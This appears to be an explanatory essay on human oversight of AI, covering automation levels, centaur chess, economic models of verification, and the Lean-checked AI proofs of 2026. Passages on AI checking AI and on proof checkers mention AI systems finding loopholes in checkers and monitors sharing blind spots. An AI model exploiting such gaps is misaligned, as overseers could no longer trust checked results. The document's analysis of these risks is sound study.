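# Humans and AI on the hardest tasks: when human review is needed and how oversight is divided

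## What a human in the loop does

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers all the ways people direct, check, correct or stop an AI system's work. Its best-known form is the "human in the loop", a person who must act or give approval before the system's output takes effect. Hospitals, banks and armies all use the phrase, and European law requires some human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Engineers and psychologists developed much of the vocabulary between the 1960s and 2000 for undersea robots, chemical plants and aircraft, and a good part of what they learned about people who supervise machines still applies.

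The phrase "human in the loop" conveys very little on its own. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless. The definition covers both a radiologist who rereads every scan and a clerk who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day.

### The jobs a person can hold

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The tool highlights suspicious regions and gives each scan a probability of bleeding. Humans could do at least six jobs alongside it.

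Someone sets the goal by deciding what the tool should look for and how many false alarms the hospital will accept in order to miss fewer bleeds. Someone may also do part of the work, such as reading the kinds of scan that the tool handles badly. A radiologist may approve each output before anyone treats the patient. That makes the radiologist a reviewer, someone who checks an AI output and can accept, change or reject it. If the tool reorders the queue of waiting scans by itself, a person may watch the queue and step in when the order looks wrong. Later, a senior radiologist can audit past diagnoses while a safety officer looks for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients or scanners change. Someone is also accountable for the result to the patient, to management or in court.

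One person can hold several of these jobs, but the jobs serve different purposes. Approval can protect the patient whose scan is under review, whereas an audit usually comes too late for that patient and can only lead to better tools or procedures for later patients. Answering for the result is the easiest job to assign badly. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible without giving them the means to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of control.

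Discussions of humans in the loop pay too little attention to goal-setting. J.C.R. Licklider, an early theorist of interactive computing, put it first in his 1960 division of labour between people and computers. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) summarises that division: people set goals, form hypotheses, determine criteria and evaluate results, while computers do the routine preparatory work. People do most of their tasks before there is any output to approve.

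Two of the six jobs have their own names, "in the loop" and "on the loop." A human is in the loop when the system waits for a person's approval before acting, as when an email program drafts a reply but doesn't send it until its owner presses "send." A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the car speeds up and slows down without asking, and the driver can brake at any moment. If the person does nothing, the email stays unsent but the car keeps driving. A person on the loop can therefore change the outcome only if there is enough time to notice and react between the machine's decision and its consequences. Without that time, the person is in practice an auditor, who can only review what the system has already done.

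### Four meanings of "hardest"

People who expect humans to keep the hardest tasks can mean several things by "hardest". They may mean tasks that are hard to do, tasks that are hard to check because confirming the output is right takes a lot of time, skill or money, or tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They may also mean tasks that depend on a contested choice of values, where informed people want different outcomes and more information would not bring them to agree.

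The difficulty of a task often doesn't match how hard it is to check, how much harm an error can do, or whether it requires a value judgement. Building a timetable for a school of a thousand pupils is hard, but a simple program can quickly confirm that no pupil has to be in two rooms at once. A current AI system can summarise a three-thousand-page court file in minutes, but somebody has to read the file to be sure that the summary left out nothing important. Typing a dose into a drug pump is easy, and a second nurse can easily check it, but a misplaced decimal point can kill. Ranking patients for a donated kidney is a trivial calculation once there is a rule, but computing power cannot settle whether the rule should favour the sickest patients or those who would live longest with the new organ.

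A more capable AI system directly reduces only the first kind of difficulty. It may make the second kind worse if its work becomes too fast or intricate for a reviewer to follow.

### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a person and an AI system do better together depends on what they are compared with. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right, an AI system alone gets 90, and the doctor using the AI gets 85. This is augmentation, because the doctor does better with the AI than without it. It is not synergy, which requires the pair to beat both the doctor alone and the AI alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, makes the same distinction and adds that an improvement can show augmentation but never synergy where an AI-alone result would make no sense, such as when the outcome is how much a person has learned.

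Augmentation can be enough for a hospital that has to employ the doctor anyway. But if the hospital could run the AI alone, these figures suggest that adding the doctor would mean five fewer correct diagnoses per hundred cases. The hospital may still want the doctor, perhaps because somebody must answer to the patient or because the choice of treatment involves values. A study that compared only doctors with and without AI would not measure the accuracy lost by adding the doctor.

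### Levels of automation and Bainbridge's ironies

Wilson and colleagues trace the "loop" in "human in the loop" to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which signals run from sensors to a controller and instructions run back to the motors. An operator is literally in the loop if this path also passes through them. Wilson and colleagues object that a system for deciding cases has no such return path, so the metaphor obscures what the person contributes.

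The same research produced the first widely used scale of automation, which has ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles. At level one the computer gives no help. At levels two to four it offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves. At level six it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level seven it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports afterwards. At level ten it ignores the person altogether. The boundary between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels five and six.

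A single scale was too coarse to describe a whole system. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of automation. The CT tool would score high on analysis and low on choosing a treatment. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman later objected to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Tong illustrates his view with the digital camera, which automates a great deal while the photographer still controls the picture.

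None of these schemes establishes whether a person can do the job that a given level assigns. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines that question for the operators of industrial plants. It starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate, so the human job becomes an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator usually still has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both duties are harder than they look.

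Taking over is hard because the operator has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong. This requires more skill than normal, and skills fade without use. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm has not had that time.

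Even a highly motivated person cannot keep visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can help, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The deeper problem is that the operator must judge whether the computer's decisions are right, even though the computer was installed because it decides better and faster than the operator. The operator cannot check the decisions in real time and can only consider whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She cited a 1980 experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

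Part of Bainbridge's argument depends on speed, and that part may apply less to AI that writes reports or reads scans. A draft contract can wait a day for review, and Bainbridge concluded that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. But more time does not settle whose judgement should prevail, and that question becomes more pressing as the machine improves. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable while the ironies remained.

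Bainbridge still expected people to stay, because some operations would not be worth the cost of automating and the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. Neither reason depends much on people being exceptionally capable.

### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess shows what happens to the human contribution as the machine improves, though it is a narrow test. Playing well is hard, but the goal is fixed, a mistake loses half a point or a point, and nobody disputes what counts as a win.

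In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a game under standard tournament conditions. Kasparov then took up the idea that humans and machines should play as partners, which he describes in *The Chess Master and the Computer*. Such teams became known as centaurs. Between 2005 and 2008 eight "freestyle" tournaments let entrants use any programs they liked, and according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) the teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines, an example of synergy. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's lesson from freestyle chess that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong computer, and could also beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

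University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by computers from the same years, using a later and stronger chess program (an "engine") to evaluate the moves. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the move the engine rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

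The advantage of adding a human then shrank, first in fast games. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) reports a discussion among computer-chess enthusiasts, some of whom thought that humans no longer added value at ninety minutes a game but still did at a day per move. Correspondence chess is played at that slower pace, and players may consult engines. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87% of the games in the final of the 28th world correspondence championship were draws. The new champion said that players succeed by feeding the computer more good ideas than their opponents do.

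In the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship final, which ended in 2022, very few games were won through play. Jon Edwards took the title with two wins and fourteen draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one of those wins came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and the other against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding similar results, the other 120 games produced one win. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98% in many correspondence tournaments.

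Edwards has given two different accounts of what he still contributed. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, denied that the best computers had simply prevailed and described his long-term plans as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". His article *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is more pessimistic. In 2017 he could still beat the Russian correspondence champion with a prepared twelfth move that engines undervalued at shallow search depth. After engines based on neural networks arrived, he thought the main remaining hope might be slow manoeuvring in positions with a fixed pawn structure. His example from the final was a game in which he manoeuvred this way for dozens of moves and drew.

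A draw rate of 98% means that whatever the humans add almost never changes a result, though it does not show that they add nothing, since it does not compare a team with an engine playing alone. *Modeling the Centaur* suggests one reason the humans change so few results. Its experiment paired an engine with a program that imitates human play. In principle, combining their moves could have helped a lot, but knowing when to overrule the engine was difficult, and a chess expert could identify only a small part of the situations in which the weaker partner had the advantage. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* adds that as the engine improves, a person has fewer chances to improve on its move but remains just as free to replace it with a worse one.

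People still contributed in some forms of chess played with computers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) followed the same players through ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine chess, in which the programs play by themselves and people only select, tune and manage them. Once engines came in, skill at working with them replaced skill at chess in explaining who won. Players with that skill were no more likely than others to be good at chess, and sometimes less likely.

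## The argument that people will stay on the hardest tasks

In correspondence chess, people still take part but almost never change the result. Those who expect people to matter more in science, medicine or business give at least five reasons, often several at once. The reasons are worth separating because some hold only while AI is worse than people at something, while others would hold even if AI were better at everything.

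| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven ability | AI covers many problems at moderate depth. The hardest problems need a depth that only people have. | People working with AI will beat AI alone on hard problems. |
| Weak links | Every step of a job has to go well. AI cannot do some of the steps. | The human steps limit the whole result and become more valuable. |
| Verification | AI output gets cheaper much faster than human checking does. Nobody can rely on output that nobody has checked. | Checking becomes the scarce human job. |
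| Accountability | Somebody must answer for serious harm. An AI system cannot. | A person or a firm has to stand behind the result. |
| Values | What is worth doing depends on what people care about. Skill does not settle that. | People should choose the goals. |

The arguments from uneven ability and weak links are forecasts about who will do the work, while those from accountability and values are claims about who should have a role. People can lose a role they should have kept.

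### Uneven ability

The mathematician Terence Tao made the uneven-ability argument in Patel's March 2026 interview, *Terence Tao*. He said that hybrids of people and AI would dominate mathematics "for a lot longer" because AI excels at breadth and human experts excel at depth.

Part of Tao's evidence came from about 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about fifty. Almost all of these had hardly any literature, and the typical solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. Then the solutions by AI alone stopped, even though three projects had tried leading models on every problem in the collection. Tao put the success rate on any given problem at 1% or 2%. He compared the systems to machines that can jump higher than any person but can't grab a handhold partway up a cliff and climb on from there. Human collaborators build on a failed attempt,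 but a new AI session began with no memory of the last one. He expected more from people working with AI than from AI alone on a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

The claim about depth was soon outdated. In September the computer scientist Amit Sahai wrote that the AI systems he had worked with were already producing "beautiful new ideas", not just fast calculations. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) expected all mathematicians to learn what it is like to be unable to keep up. The same month, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, signed a declaration that AI could now solve major open problems in many fields. Tao (2026) published the declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. By October, according to Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) in *Mathematics of the Future*, AI could produce a decent and sometimes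 excellent result within an hour with little or no human help. In December, Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, listed proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis among recent AI results.

In March, Tao had said that replacing people would take further breakthroughs. By October he had revised his account of what AI could do. In the lecture slides *Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), he wrote that people could increasingly often get solutions to open problems without special expertise. He still called AI's ability "jagged", but he now described its strengths and weaknesses differently. He considered it astounding at tasks that are objectively checkable, fully digital and backed by plenty of data, but inadequate at tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data.

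Tao also pointed out that most problems at the frontier remain unsolved despite massive computation, and that mathematical difficulty has no upper limit. For example, Calegari (2026) notes in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that the more than 700 papers OpenAI released on October 6 barely addressed the central problems of the Langlands program, a large web of conjectures connecting number theory to other fields. Unlimited difficulty guarantees that there will always be open problems, but AI's failure at a problem is no reason to think that a person will solve it.

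### Weak links

Economists have an argument that people will stay on the hardest tasks, and it can hold even when AI is better at most of a job. It comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and is named after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas illustrates it with a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat, neither of whom has done most of the job in any useful sense.

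In an O-ring model the qualities of the steps multiply:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a job has ten steps and a person does each at a quality of 0.9. Output is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. If machines raise nine of the steps to 0.99, output rises to about 0.82. Before automation, improving the person's quality on the remaining step from 0.9 to 0.95 would have added about 0.02 to output. Afterward, it adds about 0.05, because it is multiplied by the much higher combined quality of the other nine steps.

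Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that a worker has a fixed amount of time, so automating some tasks leaves more time for the rest. Suppose a worker has three hours for three equal tasks, and quality is proportional to time, with one hour giving a quality of 1. The worker alone produces 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a machine of quality *m* takes one task, the worker can spend an hour and a half on each of the others, and output becomes 1.5 × 1.5 × *m*. This is higher than before once *m* exceeds 0.44, when the machine is still less than half as good as the worker was. Handing over a second task raises output further once *m* exceeds 0.75. The worker then spends all three hours on the last task, so handing that over raises output only if *m* exceeds 3.

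This is why Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, and that forecasts that average the risk across tasks overstate how many people AI will displace. People who cite weak links tend to overlook that the three tasks in the example were equally hard. The worker keeps the last task because it hasn't been automated, much as the operators in Bainbridge's industrial plants kept whatever the designers had failed to automate.

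The protection also ends, in this example when *m* passes 3. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He uses weak links to explain why large economic gains will be delayed until most of the links are automated. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary study of key sectors of the US economy, reports that the task-level productivity of capital has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of labour. At a three-point difference, capital's productivity relative to labour's doubles in a little over twenty years, even without a sudden jump in AI.

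Economists disagree about how far automation will eventually go. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo in which machines eventually take over every task that growth depends on. People still earn wages, but their share of total income shrinks towards zero, and Restrepo concludes that "we won't be missed". Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, derive the conditions under which automation stops partway or becomes complete. Even complete automation is slow in their model, because the share of tasks that people do falls as a power law. If the share were inversely proportional to time, it would halve between year 10 and year 20 but not halve again until year 40.

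People can also lose a step that they do better than AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model production as a sequence in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one chain. Suppose a person does the middle step of three in ten minutes, while the AI's version is equivalent to fourteen minutes of work once somebody has fixed its extra mistakes. If it takes three minutes to pass the work to the person and three more to pass it back, the human version takes sixteen minutes, and the firm does better to let the AI do all three steps. This weakens both the uneven-ability argument and the weak-link argument, because people keep a step only if their advantage at it outweighs the time lost in passing the work back and forth.

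### The cost of checking

In his March interview with Patel, Tao said that AI had driven the cost of generating ideas almost to zero, and that the bottleneck had moved to evaluating them. Journals were already reporting floods of AI-generated submissions. Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy on a similar observation. It has two costs for each task, which in simplified form are:

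cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to check = expert's wage × time until the truth emerges ÷ expert's experience

A firm gains from automating a task when automation costs less than the wage of a person doing it. It can afford to check the output when checking costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. A compiler might catch an error in milliseconds, but it might take years to learn whether a venture capital investment was sound. This delay adds to the cost of checking even if the review takes ten minutes, because the reviewer is responsible for as long as a mistake could remain hidden. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can anticipate how things will turn out.

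Computing power can grow as fast as people build data centres, but human experience accumulates slowly and, in the model, can also shrink. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, which AI now takes over. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop". In the long run, an expert's experience is proportional to hours of practice, so halving the practice would double the cost of checking at a given wage. The labels and corrections that the remaining experts produce as they review also become training data for automating their own field.

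The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI agents can do cost-effectively minus the share that people can afford to check. An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little prompting. Because the gap is a net figure, it can understate how many tasks agents can do that people cannot afford to check. Suppose agents can do 60% of tasks cost-effectively and people can afford to check 50%, but only 30% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is ten percentage points, even though agents can cost-effectively do 30% of all tasks that nobody can afford to check.

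The two costs divide work into four regimes, shown here with an everyday illustration of each.

| Regime | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial zone | Yes | Yes | Code that has to pass a fixed set of tests |
| Runaway risk zone | Yes | No | A ten-year corporate strategy |
| Human artisan zone | No | Yes | Mending a leaking pipe in an old house |
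| Pure tacit zone | No | No | Rebuilding trust between two hostile departments |

This model is more a warning that humans won't stay in the loop as checkers than a forecast that they will, though people often read it as a forecast. A firm gets the savings from unchecked work, while much of the damage falls on others or appears years later, so it has good reason to deploy agents even in the runaway risk zone. Catalini and colleagues call the current human-in-the-loop arrangement unstable. They reply to Restrepo that people "will indeed be missed", which does not imply that people will still be there.

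Checking is also human partly by definition in the model. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a programmer writes an automated test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution, so only human checks are left as verification. How much is left is an empirical question that the model can't settle, because its cost curves are assumptions. The amount could be small in some very difficult fields. People can use an AI-generated proof or protein structure without understanding how the AI found it, provided they can confirm the answer. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and contrast it with the drug thalidomide, which chemists could make before biologists could establish its long-term effects.

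### When AI checks AI

If a second AI system can do the checking, the cost of checking also falls with the price of computing, and the asymmetry central to the verification argument seems to disappear. Catalini and colleagues reply that relying on AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots.

The size of the problem depends on how much the two systems' blind spots overlap. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and a second AI catches 90% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise them all, 10 get through. If half of the errors come from a blind spot that both systems share, those 50 get through along with 5 of the others, for a total of 55. A firm that assumed the two systems were independent would expect only 10.

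Despite that serious failure, a person might not do better. A human reviewer would have to catch more than 45 of the 100 errors to beat the flawed AI checker, and reviewers miss a great deal. Even a person who catches fewer errors overall might still be worth adding after the AI checker if their blind spots are different. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for shared blind spots is large, but they do not measure it. It presumably varies with how differently developers build and train the two systems.

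Some checkers avoid the problem of shared blind spots because they don't rely on an AI's judgement. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that mechanically confirms each step of a formally written proof. Tao warned in the interview with Patel that even such a checker must have no loopholes, because AI systems trained by trial and error are very good at finding them.

AI checkers therefore weaken the verification argument considerably, but they don't remove it. Someone still has to find out how many errors a checker misses by comparing its verdicts with what turned out to be true. When the truth emerges quickly, a few people can test a checker that then handles millions of outputs. If the truth takes ten years to emerge, nobody knows how good the AI checker is, but nobody has good evidence about the human reviewer either. The argument can still hold if AI becomes better than people at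 the work itself, but it no longer holds if AI also becomes the better checker and people have solid evidence of that.

### Someone to answer for the result

The accountability argument does not depend on AI being worse than people, because even a more capable AI system can't pay compensation from its own savings or lose a medical licence. Catalini and colleagues, who make a version of this argument, expect patients and clients to pay a doctor or engineer more for guaranteeing an answer than for producing it. They also expect software companies to compete on how much risk they can insure, and to sell outcomes with compensation if something goes wrong.

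The argument that someone must be responsible for the result is durable, but it supports a much smaller role for people than they usually want from it. The responsible party can be a company, and it doesn't have to review every output. A lift manufacturer can be responsible for an accident without having an engineer ride in each lift. Naming a person as responsible also doesn't by itself improve the work.

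Catalini and colleagues argue that nobody can profitably accept liability for work they cannot cheaply verify, so experienced reviewers remain essential. This seems right for new or rare kinds of work. For common kinds, an insurer could set a price from the record of past failures, as car insurers do without observing each driver. Someone would then still be accountable for failures, but humans would no longer review each case.

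Liability affects how much checking a firm has reason to pay for. A company that bears a tenth of the damage from its errors has reason to spend on checking as if the damage were a tenth as large. In the model, firms that bear almost none of the damage cut their checking budgets to the minimum, however useful the checking would have been. This is separate from the question of what the law requires.

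### Choosing the goal

Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes the values argument for mathematics. Most true theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value people assign to them. AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but in Braverman's view "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*". People set the standard by which mathematics is judged, so a faster machine cannot overtake them.

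Mathematicians may decide that a proof is worth less once a machine can produce one on demand. Critics might call this moving the goalposts, and Braverman accepts the description. But he writes that if someone invented alchemy and gold lost its value the same day, nobody would accuse the appraisers of cheating.

This argument doesn't weaken as AI improves, but people often extend it to claims that do. In a report that Tao (2026) quotes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences expects several human activities to remain essential, including identifying promising questions, providing key ideas and assessing whether AI results are reliable. Providing key ideas is a skill, and the "beautiful new ideas" that Sahai reports are evidence against treating it as exclusively human. Assessing reliability belongs with the verification argument.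 Identifying promising questions involves both predicting which ones will lead to further results, which is a skill that AI may acquire, and deciding which results would be worth having, which is a choice.

The argument also leaves open how many people would be involved. A small committee could set the goals for a very large amount of automated work. Braverman wants far more participation, and argues that a community is a credible reference point only when many of its members actively do mathematics. This is plausible for judging mathematics, since it is hard to care about a theorem one can't follow. It is less convincing in other fields, since patients, for example, can decide what they want from an operation without being able to perform one.

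People may also have the right to choose and not use it, for example by approving whatever goal an AI system suggests. Braverman says explicitly that he is arguing about what mathematicians should choose to make happen, and he worries that many already talk as if they were certain to become irrelevant.

### The case against the human in the loop

All five arguments could hold even if human involvement makes the work worse. The usability expert Jakob Nielsen thinks it already does in much analytical work, and wants people to abandon or drastically reduce the human-in-the-loop approach. In *When Humans Add Negative Value*, Nielsen (2025) cites an experiment in which an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people using the AI. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that human-AI teams did not generally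 beat whichever of the two did better alone.

His explanation is that people are bad at knowing when their own judgement is better than the machine's, so they reject its correct answers and accept its wrong ones. Nielsen adds that people grow more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise, and judge an AI's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a person. They may therefore follow the AI on routine cases and overrule it on the ones that matter most. That would be a problem for plans to reserve human judgement for the most consequential decisions.

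Nielsen makes an exception for people with rare talent. As AI improves, he expects a stage where most competent professionals make its work worse but a film director like Steven Spielberg still makes it better. He also thinks creative work still benefits from collaboration between people and AI, though he expects the human part to shrink there too.

Even a small human improvement may not justify the labour it takes. Nielsen imagines an AI that is right 95% of the time at almost no cost, and a human-AI team that is right 96% of the time but needs thirty minutes of expert labour per case. He concludes that an organisation would be right to automate fully, but that depends on how serious the errors are. The team gets one more case right in every hundred, which takes fifty hours of expert time. That is far too much time to spend preventing one badly categorised invoice, but very little if it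 prevents a missed cancer.

His evidence also comes mostly from tasks with known answers, because researchers can't show that people lower an AI's accuracy unless they know the right answer. Ten-year strategies and disputes about values hardly ever appear in these experiments. The evidence is strong against asking people to second-guess AI on questions like the hotel reviews, but it has much less bearing on work in the runaway risk zone.

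Nielsen himself leaves people an important job. He separates agency, the decision to start a task, such as which video to make, from judgement, which covers choosing how to make it and assessing quality along the way. He thinks the value of human judgement is falling rapidly but human agency remains paramount "for now". This is close to Braverman's position, although Nielsen's qualification means he sees agency as another advantage that people could lose.

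The distinction between directing the work and second-guessing it is useful, but people don't always direct the work only at the start of a task, because many choices about values come up in the middle. A doctor who rejects an AI's recommended operation because the patient would rather live with the symptoms is directing the work, even though the decision looks like an override. If the doctor instead rejects it because the scan looks normal to them, they are second-guessing the AI's reading of the scan. If the AI reads scans better, the doctor should expect to be wrong more often than right in such disagreements, unless they know something about the patient that the AI does not.

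## How people and AI divided the work in the mathematical proofs of 2026

Research mathematics is a useful example because its open problems are among the hardest tasks people attempt and software can check the answers. Producing a result involves at least five jobs: choosing the problem, finding the idea, writing the proof, checking it and explaining it to others. In 2026, AI systems did a large share of this work, though the share varied from result to result.

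### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes it as the claim that the number of primes up to *n* stays very close to what it would be if each whole number *x* independently had a 1/ln(*x*) chance of being prime. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude.

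Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to work on since he was a student. By his own account, he had been combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the part of the real problem where the same combination might succeed. Claude then did much of the technical work, some of it in an area where Alpöge considers himself not an expert. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

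An earlier attempt gives a rough idea of how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August Anthropic reported that its staff had asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis. Claude could not, but it produced a smaller new result along the way and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the work. A few months after that attempt, with an expert choosing the route, Claude succeeded. This fits Tao's forecast in March that hybrids would do better than AI alone on this problem, but it isn't evidence of synergy, which would require a run of the same model without Alpöge.

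The written version of the proof came to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge thought it unreadable and released only a formal proof written for the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines in the formal proof.

### Checking 17 million lines in a day

A mathematician who uses Lean writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks whether each step follows from earlier steps and the rules of logic. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anybody understands it. Many of the definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that people have built since 2017. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib has over 700 contributors and more than 100,000 definitions.

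The day after Alpöge's release, the people who maintain and use these tools certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

- The formal statement is correct. Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted that statement.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same raw proof file.
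- The code proves the right statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw file.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines. Experts applied their judgement to a short statement and the definitions it depends on, and they finished most of that work before the proof existed.

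Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel determined whether the proof was valid, so the result did not depend on Claude's assessment. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. Tao warned in the spring that AI systems would find any loophole, and during 2026 people used AI to find a burst of faults in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, regards the danger of an AI agent exploiting such a fault as theoretical so far, because he has not seen one do so unasked. He still wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and the community used it, among others, to check the Riemann proof. When that proof came out,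 Aaronson noted that mathematicians had retracted several AI results without Lean certificates but none with them.

### Two results in computer science

People had much less to do in Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on since 1999. The hypothesis is that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all hold at once, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". That phrase covers only the core algorithm. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the paper's web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts".

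Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had a larger role in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. They verified, simplified and clarified the main ideas, which they credit to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them calling those ideas "entirely generated by AI".

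| Job | Riemann hypothesis | Exponential Time Hypothesis (Anthropic) | Minimum spanning tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Alpöge, from a question posed in 1859 | Computer scientists posed it in 1999 | Researchers posed it decades ago |
| Finding the idea | Alpöge and Claude | Claude | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Writing the proof | Alpöge and Claude, in Lean | Claude, with researchers helping on presentation | The authors, from the model's ideas |
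| Checking it | The Lean community, with several checkers | Lean, with AI models reviewing the formal proof | The authors |
| Explaining it | Other mathematicians with AI, so far in part | Researchers with Claude, so far in part | The authors |

People had singled out all three problems long before any AI worked on them. They therefore set the goals, but this took little effort, since anyone can pick a famous problem from a list. Nobody had asked for Claude's smaller result in August, so in that case people didn't set even the goal. Finding ideas moved further towards AI than any other job, although many mathematicians had expected to keep it.

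Less famous work can involve more exchange between people and AI. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) built on a bound its author had already proved for networks in which every point is linked to every other. GPT-6 Astra extended the bound to all networks. After a conversation with a colleague, the author also suspected that a known method could lead to a new algorithm. GPT-6 Astra quickly worked out the first part and identified the main obstacle. Claude Opus 5.5 then did most of the translation into Lean, while GPT-6 Astra reviewed the code. Using models from two companies should reduce shared blind spots, but GPT-6 Astra had also produced much of the mathematics it was reviewing.

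### What a proof checker leaves to people

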